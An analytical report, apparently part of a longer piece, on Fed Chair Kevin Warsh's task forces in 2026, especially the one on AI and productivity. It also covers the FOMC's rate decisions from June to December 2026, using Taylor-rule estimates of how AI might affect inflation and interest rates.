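Warsh acted on his call for better data and newer models by creating five task forces, which he announced on June 17, 2026, at his first press conference as chair. He left them the questions on which his case for lower rates depends. Reporters asked whether he still saw productivity as a reason to cut rates, and whether AI was adding more to demand or to supply. He ended both answers by saying he had a task force for that, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). He did say that supply and demand were in a race, and that supply might well expand but would take longer.

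### The five task forces

Warsh asked each group to start from first principles, question current practice and propose changes to the FOMC. Three people from outside the Fed lead each group, with help from Fed staff. The Federal Reserve (2026) named the leaders on July 9.

| Task force | Subject | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | How the Fed explains its decisions | Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga, Mervyn King |
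| Balance sheet policy | Costs and benefits of the Fed's current bond holdings | Karen Dynan, Raghuram Rajan, Jeremy Stein |
| Data | Better and faster information about the economy | Raj Chetty, Doug McMillon, Kevin Murphy |
| Productivity and jobs | Economic effects of AI and other general-purpose technologies | Marc Andreessen, Charles Jones, Asha Sharma |
| Inflation frameworks | What drives inflation and how the Fed should respond | Greg Mankiw, Thomas Sargent, William White |

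Warsh hoped that "most, if not all" of the groups would finish by the end of the year. In October he cautioned that some might miss the deadline, as Brown reported in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (2026). The Fed had already raised rates in September, before the groups' recommendations were due.

Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Central Banks in a Bind* that Fed governor Christopher Waller had responded to the task forces with a "somewhat skeptical" statement. Posen said he had some sympathy with it.

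### Data and inflation

In June, Warsh complained that most official data come from old-fashioned surveys with too few responses and outdated questions. He said company executives know at once what is happening in their businesses, while the Fed waits for figures, such as the monthly payroll count, that may not be useful until their third revision. He wanted the data task force to consider private sources and analytical tools "made possible by AI". He did not want to overhaul the national accounts, which other agencies compile.

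Two of the three leaders have worked with data of this kind. Moskowitz writes in *Federal Reserve taps four Harvard economists to serve* that Chetty, a Harvard economist, runs a research group that uses large datasets instead of surveys and has tracked the economy in nearly real time. McMillon used to run Walmart. Murphy is an economist at the University of Chicago.

Steve Kamin, a former Fed official, didn't expect much from the group, because hundreds of Fed economists already look for new data. Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Kansas City Fed, thought private and online prices could at least give the Fed something to compare with official figures. Both spoke to the Washington Examiner for *Warsh's task forces are set to transform the Fed* (2026). Private data would have been useful during a government shutdown that, as the article noted, had delayed key official surveys.

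Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026), an op-ed advising all five groups, raises a more specific objection. It estimates that sampling error, which comes from checking only some prices, accounts for just a few percent of the variation in inflation around its trend. Most of the rest comes from real but temporary price changes. The survey of a billion prices that Warsh had described to the Senate would remove only the sampling error. If that error makes up 4 percent of the variance, removing it would multiply the typical miss by √0.96, or about 0.98, so an estimate of underlying inflation that is usually off by 0.5 points would be off by 0.49.

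The Dallas Fed's trimmed average, the type of measure Warsh prefers, drops more of the largest price increases than of the smallest because goods prices used to fall regularly relative to services prices. That pattern has changed, and the op-ed estimates that from 2021 the measure understated trend inflation by perhaps a third of a percentage point. Under the Taylor rule, an error of that size makes the prescribed interest rate half a percentage point too low.

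The op-ed suggests that the Fed most needs data on quantities. If AI lets companies supply more, prices fall and the quantity sold rises, whereas a surge in demand raises both. To tell the two apart, economists need the price and quantity from the same sale, which no American statistical agency collects systematically. Retailers' checkout records contain both, so McMillon's experience could be more useful than it looks. These records could help show whether AI is adding more to demand or to supply for goods in shops, but they contain much less about hospitals or law firms.

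The inflation task force comes closest to what Warsh wanted when he attacked the Fed's models. Mankiw, a Harvard economist, chaired President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers. Sargent is a Nobel laureate, and White was an economic adviser at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Warsh asked them to examine what causes inflation and how far the Fed is responsible for it. He excluded the 2 percent inflation target from the review until the Fed had shown that it could meet the target.

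The op-ed urges this group to have the FOMC publish in advance how it would respond when inflation misses the target. Warsh could accept that and still refuse to forecast rates, since such a rule only describes what the Fed would do under given conditions. He had declined to give senators anything similar for productivity.

### The critics of the AI task force

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Jones, a Stanford economist, was on leave at the AI company Anthropic. Sharma is an executive vice president at Microsoft and runs its Xbox business.

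At a Senate hearing in July, Senator Raphael Warnock said that all three leaders had worked directly for or with AI labs. He asked Warsh to answer yes or no on whether the Fed would add someone with a different view, such as a representative of workers whose lives AI might upend. Warsh did not answer yes or no, according to the transcript in *Warnock Pushes Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh to Implement Artificial Intelligence Policy*, from the senator's office. He said that one of the three was an academic who had studied how earlier technologies displaced workers, and that the leaders were "not the deciders" because the 19 officials around the FOMC table would judge their conclusions. He had made the same point to the House that month, saying "We’re not outsourcing anything", according to FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI ‘hasn’t displaced workers’ so far, has boosted productivity* (2026).

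Warsh addressed who makes the decision, but advisers also influence it by choosing which evidence to present. Optimism about AI serves real financial interests because it supports the value of Andreessen's investments and of Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Andreessen said that Jones attended the November conference but did not speak because of the planned sale. As a result, the public did not hear from Jones, the group's only academic economist.

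The group's expertise may be a bigger problem than its interests. The Brookings op-ed cites a survey that asked economists to forecast growth under three scenarios for AI's abilities. Disagreement about how a given scenario would affect the economy explained roughly 50 times as much of the variance in their forecasts as disagreement about how AI would develop. Two of the group's three leaders are technology executives, who know most about AI's development, which is the less important question for these forecasts.

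### The San Francisco conference

The task force held its first public event on November 16 at the San Francisco Fed. Warsh moderated three of the four sessions. The speakers included the economists Nick Bloom of Stanford and Cecilia Rouse, president of the Brookings Institution, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026). The agenda listed nobody from a labor union.

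Max Levchin, chief executive of the consumer lender Affirm, told Warsh that AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80 percent. The two figures describe the same gain, because an engineer who builds five times as many features costs a fifth as much per feature. If engineers account for 20 percent of a company's costs, cutting that expense by 80 percent lowers total costs by 16 percent. That is still a large saving, but software is among the jobs that AI does best.

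Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, said that twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier. This is some evidence that AI makes it easier to start a company, but weaker evidence that it raises output per hour. Erik Wexler, who runs the nonprofit health system Providence, said that tools for transcribing appointments were saving some physicians two to four hours a day. The time saved raises measured output only if the physicians use it to see more patients.

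These accounts show what AI can do in companies that use it well, but Warsh himself said that day that national productivity growth had not clearly broken out.

Andreessen explained why it might not. He divided the economy into industries that change quickly, such as technology and media, and those that change slowly, such as health care, education and housing. He argued that regulation and weak competition hold back the slow group, which "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". He therefore expected less growth than the utopians predicted and fewer lost jobs than the doomers predicted.

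Suppose productivity grows 1.5 percent a year everywhere, and AI doubles that rate in a third of the economy. Total growth is then:

(1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1.5) = 2 percent

If every industry starts with 1.5 percent growth, doubling the rate in a third of the economy adds half a point to the total. But Andreessen's fast industries presumably grew faster to begin with. If they had been growing 3 percent a year and the rest 0.75 percent, the total would also start at 1.5 percent, and doubling the fast group's rate alone would raise it to 2.5 percent. That is the extra percentage point Warsh had hoped for in 2025.

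The extra growth would probably shrink over time. As software gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things like nursing and rent, so industries with fast productivity growth count for less in total growth. If people kept buying the products of fast and slow industries in fixed proportions, the extra point of growth would fall to about 0.8 points after five years and 0.3 after twenty.

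In the half-point case, if pay grows as before and firms pass on all their savings, inflation falls by half a point, which lowers the Taylor-rule rate by 0.75 points. With a σ of 1, the neutral rate rises by half a point, leaving room for only one quarter-point cut. Andreessen's argument, if correct, therefore makes AI much less important for interest rates in either direction.

He may overstate the legal barriers, since Providence could use its transcription tools under existing law. His argument also suits an investor, because it presents regulation as the main obstacle to growth and suggests that AI won't destroy many jobs. But someone who only wanted to promote AI would be unlikely to warn that the economy "may just continue to stagnate".

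### Three scenarios for the economy

Warsh opened the conference with three scenarios from the Fed's staff. According to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026), he called AI "super intelligence", or SI, throughout the speech because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but Warsh used it for AI in general. The Fed had described the task force's subject as "artificial intelligence" in July and later changed only the name.

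The staff had used simplified economic models to produce the scenarios, which Warsh said were illustrations and not forecasts. He added that the most accurate outcome was probably one the staff hadn't described (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

He said wider use of AI had "important implications for monetary policy", Inquisitr reported, but he did not mention inflation or say what the scenarios meant for interest rates. The table's growth and unemployment columns summarize what Warsh said. The last two columns, in percentage points, are inferred from the Taylor rule and assume that the policy rate was right to begin with.

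| Scenario | Growth (Warsh) | Unemployment (Warsh) | Change in inflation (inferred) | Change in policy rate (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Persistently above average | Close to full employment | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Displaced workers | Above average | Above full-employment levels | −0.5 | −0.75 to −1.75 |
| Disappointed investors | Slowdown, then recovery without the productivity gains | A "more notable" rise | −1 | −4 |

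The inferred rates come from adding up three changes:

change in rate = change in r* + 1.5 × change in inflation + 0.5 × change in output gap

**Shared gains.** In this scenario, workers and owners of capital both benefit from higher productivity. It is the scenario closest to the boom Warsh had predicted, but whether rates fall still depends on how much of the gain firms pass on to customers through lower prices. If growth rises by one point, raising r* by a point, and firms pass on half the gain, the prescribed rate rises by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points. If they pass on all of it, inflation falls by a full point and the prescribed rate falls by half a point. If they pass on none of it, the prescribed rate rises by a point.

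**Displaced workers.** In this scenario, AI replaces some jobs, and friction in the labor market keeps people from finding new ones. In July, Warsh had told the House that AI had not displaced workers so far. Faster growth raises r*, but inequality and fear of unemployment lower it by as much. Inflation again falls by half a point, which lowers the rate by 0.75 points. If unemployment rises by one point, a common rule of thumb puts output about 2 percent below potential, which lowers the rate by another point. But Lisa Cook had argued that such unemployment might not be slack. If the displaced workers can't do the jobs that are open, the output gap doesn't change and the rate falls by only 0.75 points.

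In one scenario, expected returns fall after heavy investment, share prices drop and the economy slows. In July, Warnock asked Warsh what would happen if AI companies never became profitable, citing a Bloomberg estimate that AI spending had reached about 8 percent of GDP. Warsh said that they would lose their funding and some investment would stop. If a quarter of that spending stopped, demand would fall by 2 percent of GDP, minus the part that had gone to imports. Households with shrinking retirement accounts would also spend less.

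Suppose AI's failure raises unemployment by 2 points, which lowers the output gap by 4 points, and reduces inflation by 1 point and r* by 0.5 points. The rate then falls by 0.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 4 points, by far the largest cut in the table.

Warsh left out the scenario that most worried his colleagues, in which demand from AI stays ahead of supply and inflation rises. Philip Jefferson described it in a speech the same month. If AI added half a point each to inflation, the output gap and r*, the prescribed rate would rise by 1.5 points. Without this scenario, the set is of limited use to a committee deciding whether to raise rates again, though the staff may have studied it privately.

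Rugaber noted that Warsh spent more time on AI's dangers than in earlier speeches. Warsh mentioned threats to critical infrastructure, because AI gives new power to "bad actors" too. He said the Fed's role was neither to advocate nor to oppose AI, a more neutral position than he had taken before his nomination.

### AI as a forecasting tool

Warsh also hopes that AI will help the Fed predict inflation. In Bangkok in October, he said AI would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy" by improving forecasts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is* (2026). He complained that economists "torture data with old-fashioned models" to find underlying inflation and said this would soon end.

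This claim is separate from his argument about productivity. AI could improve the Fed's forecasts without making hospitals or factories more productive, and vice versa. Better forecasts also don't favor lower rates. In 2021 the FOMC's forecasts were slow to reflect rising inflation, and more accurate ones would have been a reason to raise rates earlier.

The benefit could still be large. If forecasts of next year's inflation are typically off by one percentage point, a central bank that applies the Taylor rule to them sets its rate 1.5 points too high or too low. If AI reduced the typical forecast error by a quarter, the error in the rate would shrink to about 1.1 points. AI systems can also process far more prices, company reports and news than a team of economists can, and look for patterns that a simple equation misses.

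AI would be less helpful for estimating potential output, which is more important to Warsh's case. An AI system can learn from its errors in forecasting inflation by checking each forecast against the actual figure a year later, but nobody ever observes potential output, so there are no correct answers to learn from. The Brookings op-ed reports that real-time estimates of the output gap were off by 1.2 points on average over three decades and had the wrong sign in nearly one in five quarters. A 1.2-point error moves the Taylor-rule rate by 0.6 points.

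According to the op-ed, the FOMC probably cannot forecast any better than it does now. It recommends that the Fed publish its record of past errors and adjust rates cautiously until AI's effects are clearer. That advice conflicts with Warsh's 2025 view that policymakers have to make a bet. His two hopes for AI also partly conflict. Models are trained on past data, and that data will be a worse guide to future inflation if AI changes how companies set prices and hire workers as much as he expects.

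## What Warsh did with interest rates as chair, May to December 2026

Warsh took office on May 22, 2026, and the FOMC had not cut interest rates by early December. It held its target range at 3.5 to 3.75 percent in June and July, raised it by a quarter point in September and left it unchanged in October. Officials discussed AI throughout, but mostly as a source of demand that could require higher rates. Those who expected AI to lower inflation thought this would take time.

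| Meeting ended | Target range, percent | Members who preferred a higher rate | Main reason for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 17 | 3.5 to 3.75 | None | Solid growth, stable jobs, and inflation partly due to supply shocks |
| July 29 | 3.5 to 3.75 | Hammack, Kashkari, Logan | Wait for more information on inflation |
| September 16 | 3.75 to 4 | None | Inflation not falling clearly or fast enough |
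| October 28 | 3.75 to 4 | Cook, Hammack | Wait for more information |

### The June hold

All twelve members of the FOMC voted to hold interest rates at Warsh's first meeting as chair, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes (2026). A few officials saw a case for raising rates but were willing to wait. The committee also removed wording from its statement that had suggested the next move would be a cut, although Warsh had argued for lower rates for almost a year.

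By one measure, policy had loosened even though the policy rate was unchanged. Inflation had risen from about 2.9 percent in December to 4.1 percent in May, so the real rate, measured against the past year's inflation, had fallen from about 0.7 percent to −0.5 percent. Borrowers who expected the spike in energy prices to fade would have seen a smaller fall, because the real cost of a loan depends on inflation over the years of repayment.

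Most officials said that growth above potential, partly due to AI investment, could make inflation more persistent. Some said that AI would cut production costs and add to supply, but that this would probably take time. Officials named AI demand, tariffs and the conflict in the Middle East as factors that might lead them to raise rates. They were open to eventual cuts if inflation soon began to return to 2 percent, whatever the cause.

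Warsh also lacked an obvious ally. Stephen Miran, the governor who Nouriel Roubini thought might share Warsh's view of AI, had left the board. Jerome Powell had stayed on as a governor and still had a vote.

### The July dissents

In July the vote was 9 to 3. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, the presidents of the Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas Feds, wanted a quarter-point increase (Federal Reserve, 2026). Warsh voted with the majority, which hoped the inflation outlook would become clearer before the next meeting.

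The officials who favored an increase thought price pressures were broad and policy too loose. According to the minutes from the Federal Reserve (2026), a few argued that raising rates now could avoid a steeper and more costly series of increases later. In 2025 Warsh had used similar reasoning to argue for cuts, warning that officials who waited for the data would cut too late. Waiting is harmful in both cases, so the argument supports acting early only for someone who already has a good idea of where inflation is going.

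Officials disagreed about AI more openly than in June. Several thought it had raised consumer prices only in a few categories. Several others thought AI investment was already raising prices more broadly, or soon would, by adding to total demand. A few said it was too early to tell. Some expected AI to lower inflation eventually by expanding supply, but they disagreed about when.

The minutes don't identify who held which view, so opinions about AI may not have decided anyone's vote. But nobody at the meeting favored a cut, and the range of views was unfavorable to Warsh's original case. Officials had a reason to leave rates alone if they thought AI's price effects were narrow, and to raise them if they thought the effects were broad.

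### The Jackson Hole speech

When Warsh spoke at Jackson Hole on August 28, PCE inflation was 3.7 percent and unemployment was 4.1 percent. He considered the labor market consistent with full employment and said the Fed should focus mainly on prices. The Fed estimated that inflation then rose to 3.8 percent in August. The estimate was 3.6 percent under a new method that government statisticians were about to adopt, but the apparent drop from 3.7 percent came only from the change in method. In October, unemployment was still lower than a year earlier, and Warsh said that economic growth appeared to have picked up in the third quarter and that consumer spending had probably grown at a rate of more than 3 percent.

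Warsh began the speech with AI and called it "potentially a new factor of production". Economists usually count labor and capital as the factors of production and treat technology as something that makes them more productive. If AI is a separate factor, firms can use it in place of workers and machines or alongside them. The economy's capacity would then depend less on how many people are available to work, so low unemployment would be weaker evidence that the economy was near its limit.

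Firms buy this factor in tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to set charges for their models. Warsh cited reports that the two leading AI companies were selling tokens at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, over six times the rate a year earlier. Even if Americans bought all of them, $100 billion would be only about 0.3 percent of U.S. GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion.

If firms buy tokens until the last dollar's worth adds a dollar of output, another $100 billion of tokens at the same price and quality would add at most roughly 0.3 percent to GDP. Under the Taylor rule, that much extra capacity lowers the prescribed interest rate by about 0.15 percentage points, less than one ordinary cut. AI's total contribution could be larger, because the first tokens a firm buys may be worth far more than they cost and better models make each token more useful. But this estimate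 suggests that rapid growth in AI sales is weak evidence of a large increase in what the economy can produce.

Warsh asked whether and when AI would cause a significant and lasting rise in productivity. He also asked whether it would complement workers or compete with them, and how much of the benefit would go to AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud companies before it reached other businesses and consumers. The last question matters a great deal for inflation, because gains that stay with the owners of scarce chips or power plants don't lower prices for households. Eight months earlier Warsh had said AI could be structurally disinflationary, but he now treated several steps in that argument as unanswered questions.

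He also came close to conceding the objection about the neutral rate. He recalled that, before and after the 2008 crisis, economists had worried about a global glut of savings and a lack of good investments. That theory was a leading explanation for low interest rates at the time. Warsh said times had changed and "ever-expanding pools of capital" were flowing into AI infrastructure. If too few investment opportunities had kept the neutral rate down, an abundance of them should push it up, but he did not draw that conclusion.

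In 2025 Warsh had treated uncertainty about the economy's supply side as a reason to make a bet. At Jackson Hole he treated it as a reason for modesty, saying that officials can only infer supply, so any estimate of the balance between supply and demand was imprecise. The uncertainty itself supports neither a cut nor an increase, but he had become less willing to rely on his own guess.

Warsh then said the task forces' recommendations would "have no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture", though they would prepare the Fed for later ones. This kept the group studying AI's effect on productivity, which was led partly by people with interests in AI, away from the next rate vote. It also meant the group couldn't supply evidence for a cut in the near future. Warsh could still bring his own beliefs about AI to the meetings.

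Warsh's standard for current decisions was that the Fed had work to do unless it was confident that underlying inflation was moving to 2 percent "clearly and at sufficient speed". An AI boom could help meet this standard by lowering inflation, but a forecast that it would was unlikely to be enough. This standard was much more cautious than Greenspan's approach in 1996.

Warsh also put responsibility for 65 months of high inflation "squarely with the central bank". If the Fed can't blame oil prices or tariffs for high inflation, it can hardly rely on AI to lower it.

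Easy credit was another reason for Warsh not to cut rates. Companies were borrowing at rates only slightly above the government's, banks were lending freely to businesses, and Warsh said he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive. This was partly because optimism about AI had raised share prices and encouraged lenders to finance data centers. Warsh acknowledged that housing and agriculture were under strain. A cut would have helped them, but it would also have made credit cheaper for companies that could already borrow easily.

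### The September increase

On September 16 the committee voted 12 to 0 to raise the range to 3.75 to 4 percent, the first increase since July 2023. Warsh said inflation had not met the standard he set at Jackson Hole. He described the increase as removing "a dose of accommodation", which implies he thought the previous rate was stimulating the economy. The Associated Press's *Federal Reserve hikes key rate for 1st time in 3 years* (2026) presented the decision as defying Trump's demands for a cut.

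The committee described productivity growth as "strong" in the statement announcing the increase, as it had in June and July. Its members therefore agreed with Warsh that the economy was becoming more productive, but they still voted for higher rates. When a reporter asked Warsh about AI's potential economic impact, he said the Fed had set up a task force to study it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026).

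Fed staff mainly described AI as adding to price pressure, listing technology prices among the reasons that inflation was higher than a year earlier. According to the minutes, yields on government bonds maturing in two to ten years had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the July meeting, and market commentators partly blamed heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure, which competes with the government for investors' money. This gives only modest support to the argument that AI raises interest rates by increasing firms' demand for funds, because the commentators also pointed to geopolitics and to the Treasury's program of buying back its own bonds.

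The officials' forecasts supported Warsh's view of supply more than their vote did. Their median forecasts were for the economy to grow 2.4 percent in 2027 while unemployment stayed at 4.1 percent and inflation fell from 3.7 to 2.3 percent. If potential output were growing only 2 percent a year, growth that strong would normally lower unemployment slightly, so officials may have been assuming that potential output would grow somewhat faster. Yet their median forecast for the policy rate was 4.1 percent at the end of both 2026 and 2027, above the new range's midpoint of about 3.9 percent. Warsh did not submit forecasts.

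It is harder to tell whether the AI argument kept rates lower than they would have been without it. The table shows the Taylor rule applied to September's figures, assuming an r* of 1 percent and no output gap. All figures are in percent.

| Inflation figure used | Inflation | Prescribed rate |
|---|---|---|
| PCE, year to August | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| PCE without energy and many foods, year to August | 3.2 | 4.8 |
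| Officials' median PCE forecast for 2027 | 2.3 | 3.45 |

The Fed's rate was well below what the rule prescribes for current inflation. The middle row would fall to 3.9 percent only if the output gap were nearly −2 percent, which would require AI to have created a lot of spare capacity. That would be hard to reconcile with Warsh's view that the economy was at full employment. But an official who expected inflation to fall to 2.3 percent could justify the actual rate without mentioning AI. In July, Fed staff expected inflation to fall in 2027 as the effects of tariffs and the Middle East conflict faded. The low rate is therefore poor evidence that officials had accepted even the weaker version of Warsh's claim.

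### The October hold

On October 28 the committee left the range at 3.75 to 4 percent. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack wanted another increase. Warsh said more information would help the committee decide what was needed to bring inflation down. Credit had become tighter for some households and businesses since September, though he was "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight overall. Energy prices had started rising again.

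The October decision to hold rates was "a close call", according to the minutes quoted by Rogers (2026) in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*. Officials expected to raise rates further, according to Timiraos (2026) in *Fed-Vertreter sahen bei Zinspause im Oktober künftig höhere Zinsen*. Many of them were worried about demand from the AI buildout. ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) also reported concern that companies were rapidly borrowing to pay for AI, often through opaque arrangements that could threaten financial stability. Higher rates would discourage such borrowing but also make existing debts harder to refinance.

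Cook thought that AI could raise productivity significantly, but also that the investment boom might have raised the neutral rate. Someone who holds both views can be optimistic about AI and still want higher interest rates, so Cook's preference makes it hard to attribute the committee's resistance to cuts to a failure to appreciate the technology.

Warsh did not cite AI lowering inflation when he explained the hold. He said that high-tech companies were leading an investment boom that was spreading to other categories, and that these trends "bear watching". The economy was also growing faster than the Fed had thought, since statisticians had raised their estimate of growth in the first half of the year from 1.8 to 2.4 percent.

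He also announced that the FOMC would devote one of its eight meetings in 2027 to long-term strategy, with no vote on rates expected, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028. This could give officials more time to discuss questions such as AI's effect on potential output, but it would leave fewer scheduled opportunities to correct a mistake. With six rate-setting meetings a year, the average wait between them would be two months, up from about six and a half weeks with eight. The increase of about two weeks is small compared with the six to twelve months that Warsh thought a rate change takes to work.

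### Whether Warsh dropped the case for cuts

These decisions may mean that Warsh gave up his argument once he was responsible for inflation. He did not use AI to argue for lower rates at Jackson Hole or in his opening statements in September and October, and he voted for an increase. *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates* (Mueller, 2026) presented the September decision as a break with the president who had nominated him. The decision is good evidence that he wouldn't cut rates simply to please Trump, but weaker evidence that he had changed his mind about AI.

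At Jackson Hole, Warsh still said that the potential for substantially higher growth was increasing, and in Bangkok in October he expected AI to speed up productivity growth over the medium term. But he had stopped treating this as a reason to cut rates immediately, and had given the question to a task force that would report later. He seems to have postponed his case for cuts and adopted a stricter test for current decisions. These positions are compatible in principle, because a chair can think that AI will allow lower rates in 2029 and that high inflation requires higher rates in 2026.

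But postponing the case also makes it harder to test, because Warsh had never said how large the productivity gains had to be or when they had to arrive. If he can always move the date, slow progress in 2026 or 2027 wouldn't count against his case.

In *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) offered a different explanation. He argued that long-term government bond yields rose so much after the July meeting that Warsh had to sound tough at Jackson Hole to help bring them under control. Only a few weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had added to the pressure by announcing an unusual program to buy back government bonds. Brooks also thought many FOMC members believed the Fed was acting too slowly, although he disagreed with them.

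Pressure from colleagues and investors explains the absence of cuts better than it explains the exact timing of the increase. At the June and July meetings nobody wanted an immediate cut, so Warsh could not have found the votes for one even if he had been certain that AI would soon lower inflation. But he had some room to delay an increase. The committee waited in July despite three dissents, and waited again in October, when the decision was close.

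Inflation probably mattered more than either. It was well above target, unemployment was low and credit was plentiful, so most central bankers would have resisted a cut. That makes the 2026 decisions a poor test of Warsh's beliefs about AI. A better test would come if inflation fell to around 2.5 percent while productivity grew quickly. He would then have to decide whether to cut rates because of AI or keep them up because investment was still adding to demand.

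Jonathan Levin, the columnist who described Warsh's view as a long-run bet, worried that optimism about AI could lead Warsh to stop raising rates too soon. If Warsh followed the Taylor rule but overestimated potential output by 1 percent and wrongly expected AI to lower inflation by half a point, he would set the rate 1.25 points too low, the equivalent of stopping five quarter-point increases early. His statements in July and October don't show that he was already making this mistake, since he justified waiting by saying he needed information. But his optimism would be most dangerous when inflation had started to fall and it was unclear whether the Fed had done enough.

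Dan Varroney, who runs a consulting firm for trade associations, saw the opposite danger and argued that the Fed should not impose a speed limit on growth. His warning has some merit, because most officials had said in June that growth above potential could keep inflation high, and the estimate of potential behind that reasoning could be too low. The 2.4 percent pace of the first half of 2026 was sustainable if the economy can grow 3 percent a year, as Warsh suggested in 2025, but demand was growing faster than supply if the economy can grow only 2 percent, as the San Francisco Fed estimated.

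The Fed raised rates in September because inflation had been too high for more than five years and the committee judged that it was not falling fast enough, not merely because growth was strong. Warsh agreed with Varroney that growth need not cause inflation, but he also had to deal with existing inflation. Varroney's argument would be much stronger if inflation were 2 percent and officials still wanted to raise rates.

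### Expectations for the December meeting

On December 6, three days before the FOMC's next scheduled decision, Brooks expected it to raise the range by a quarter point, to 4 to 4.25 percent. *Fed rate hike all but certain* (Once, 2026) cites the mortgage banker Melissa Cohn as saying that investors had already priced in such an increase. The increase would also match the officials' September forecast of a 4.1 percent policy rate at the end of the year.

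Governor Christopher Waller, who had long been optimistic about AI and productivity, supported a possible quarter-point increase in December and did not rule out a larger one, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026). Warsh still refused to signal his decisions in public. But Trump said Warsh had called him that week to say the economy was in great shape and the Fed would therefore raise rates.

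Recent job figures had been weak, and Brooks expected Warsh to dismiss them as noise. Brooks thought the Fed was wrong to be raising rates. He compared the situation to December 2018, when the Fed raised rates, share prices fell sharply and the Fed soon changed direction.

Investors were also pricing in two more increases in 2027. Brooks thought a good part of this was a risk premium rather than a forecast, and he expected the officials' new median projection to show only one increase that year, up from none in September.
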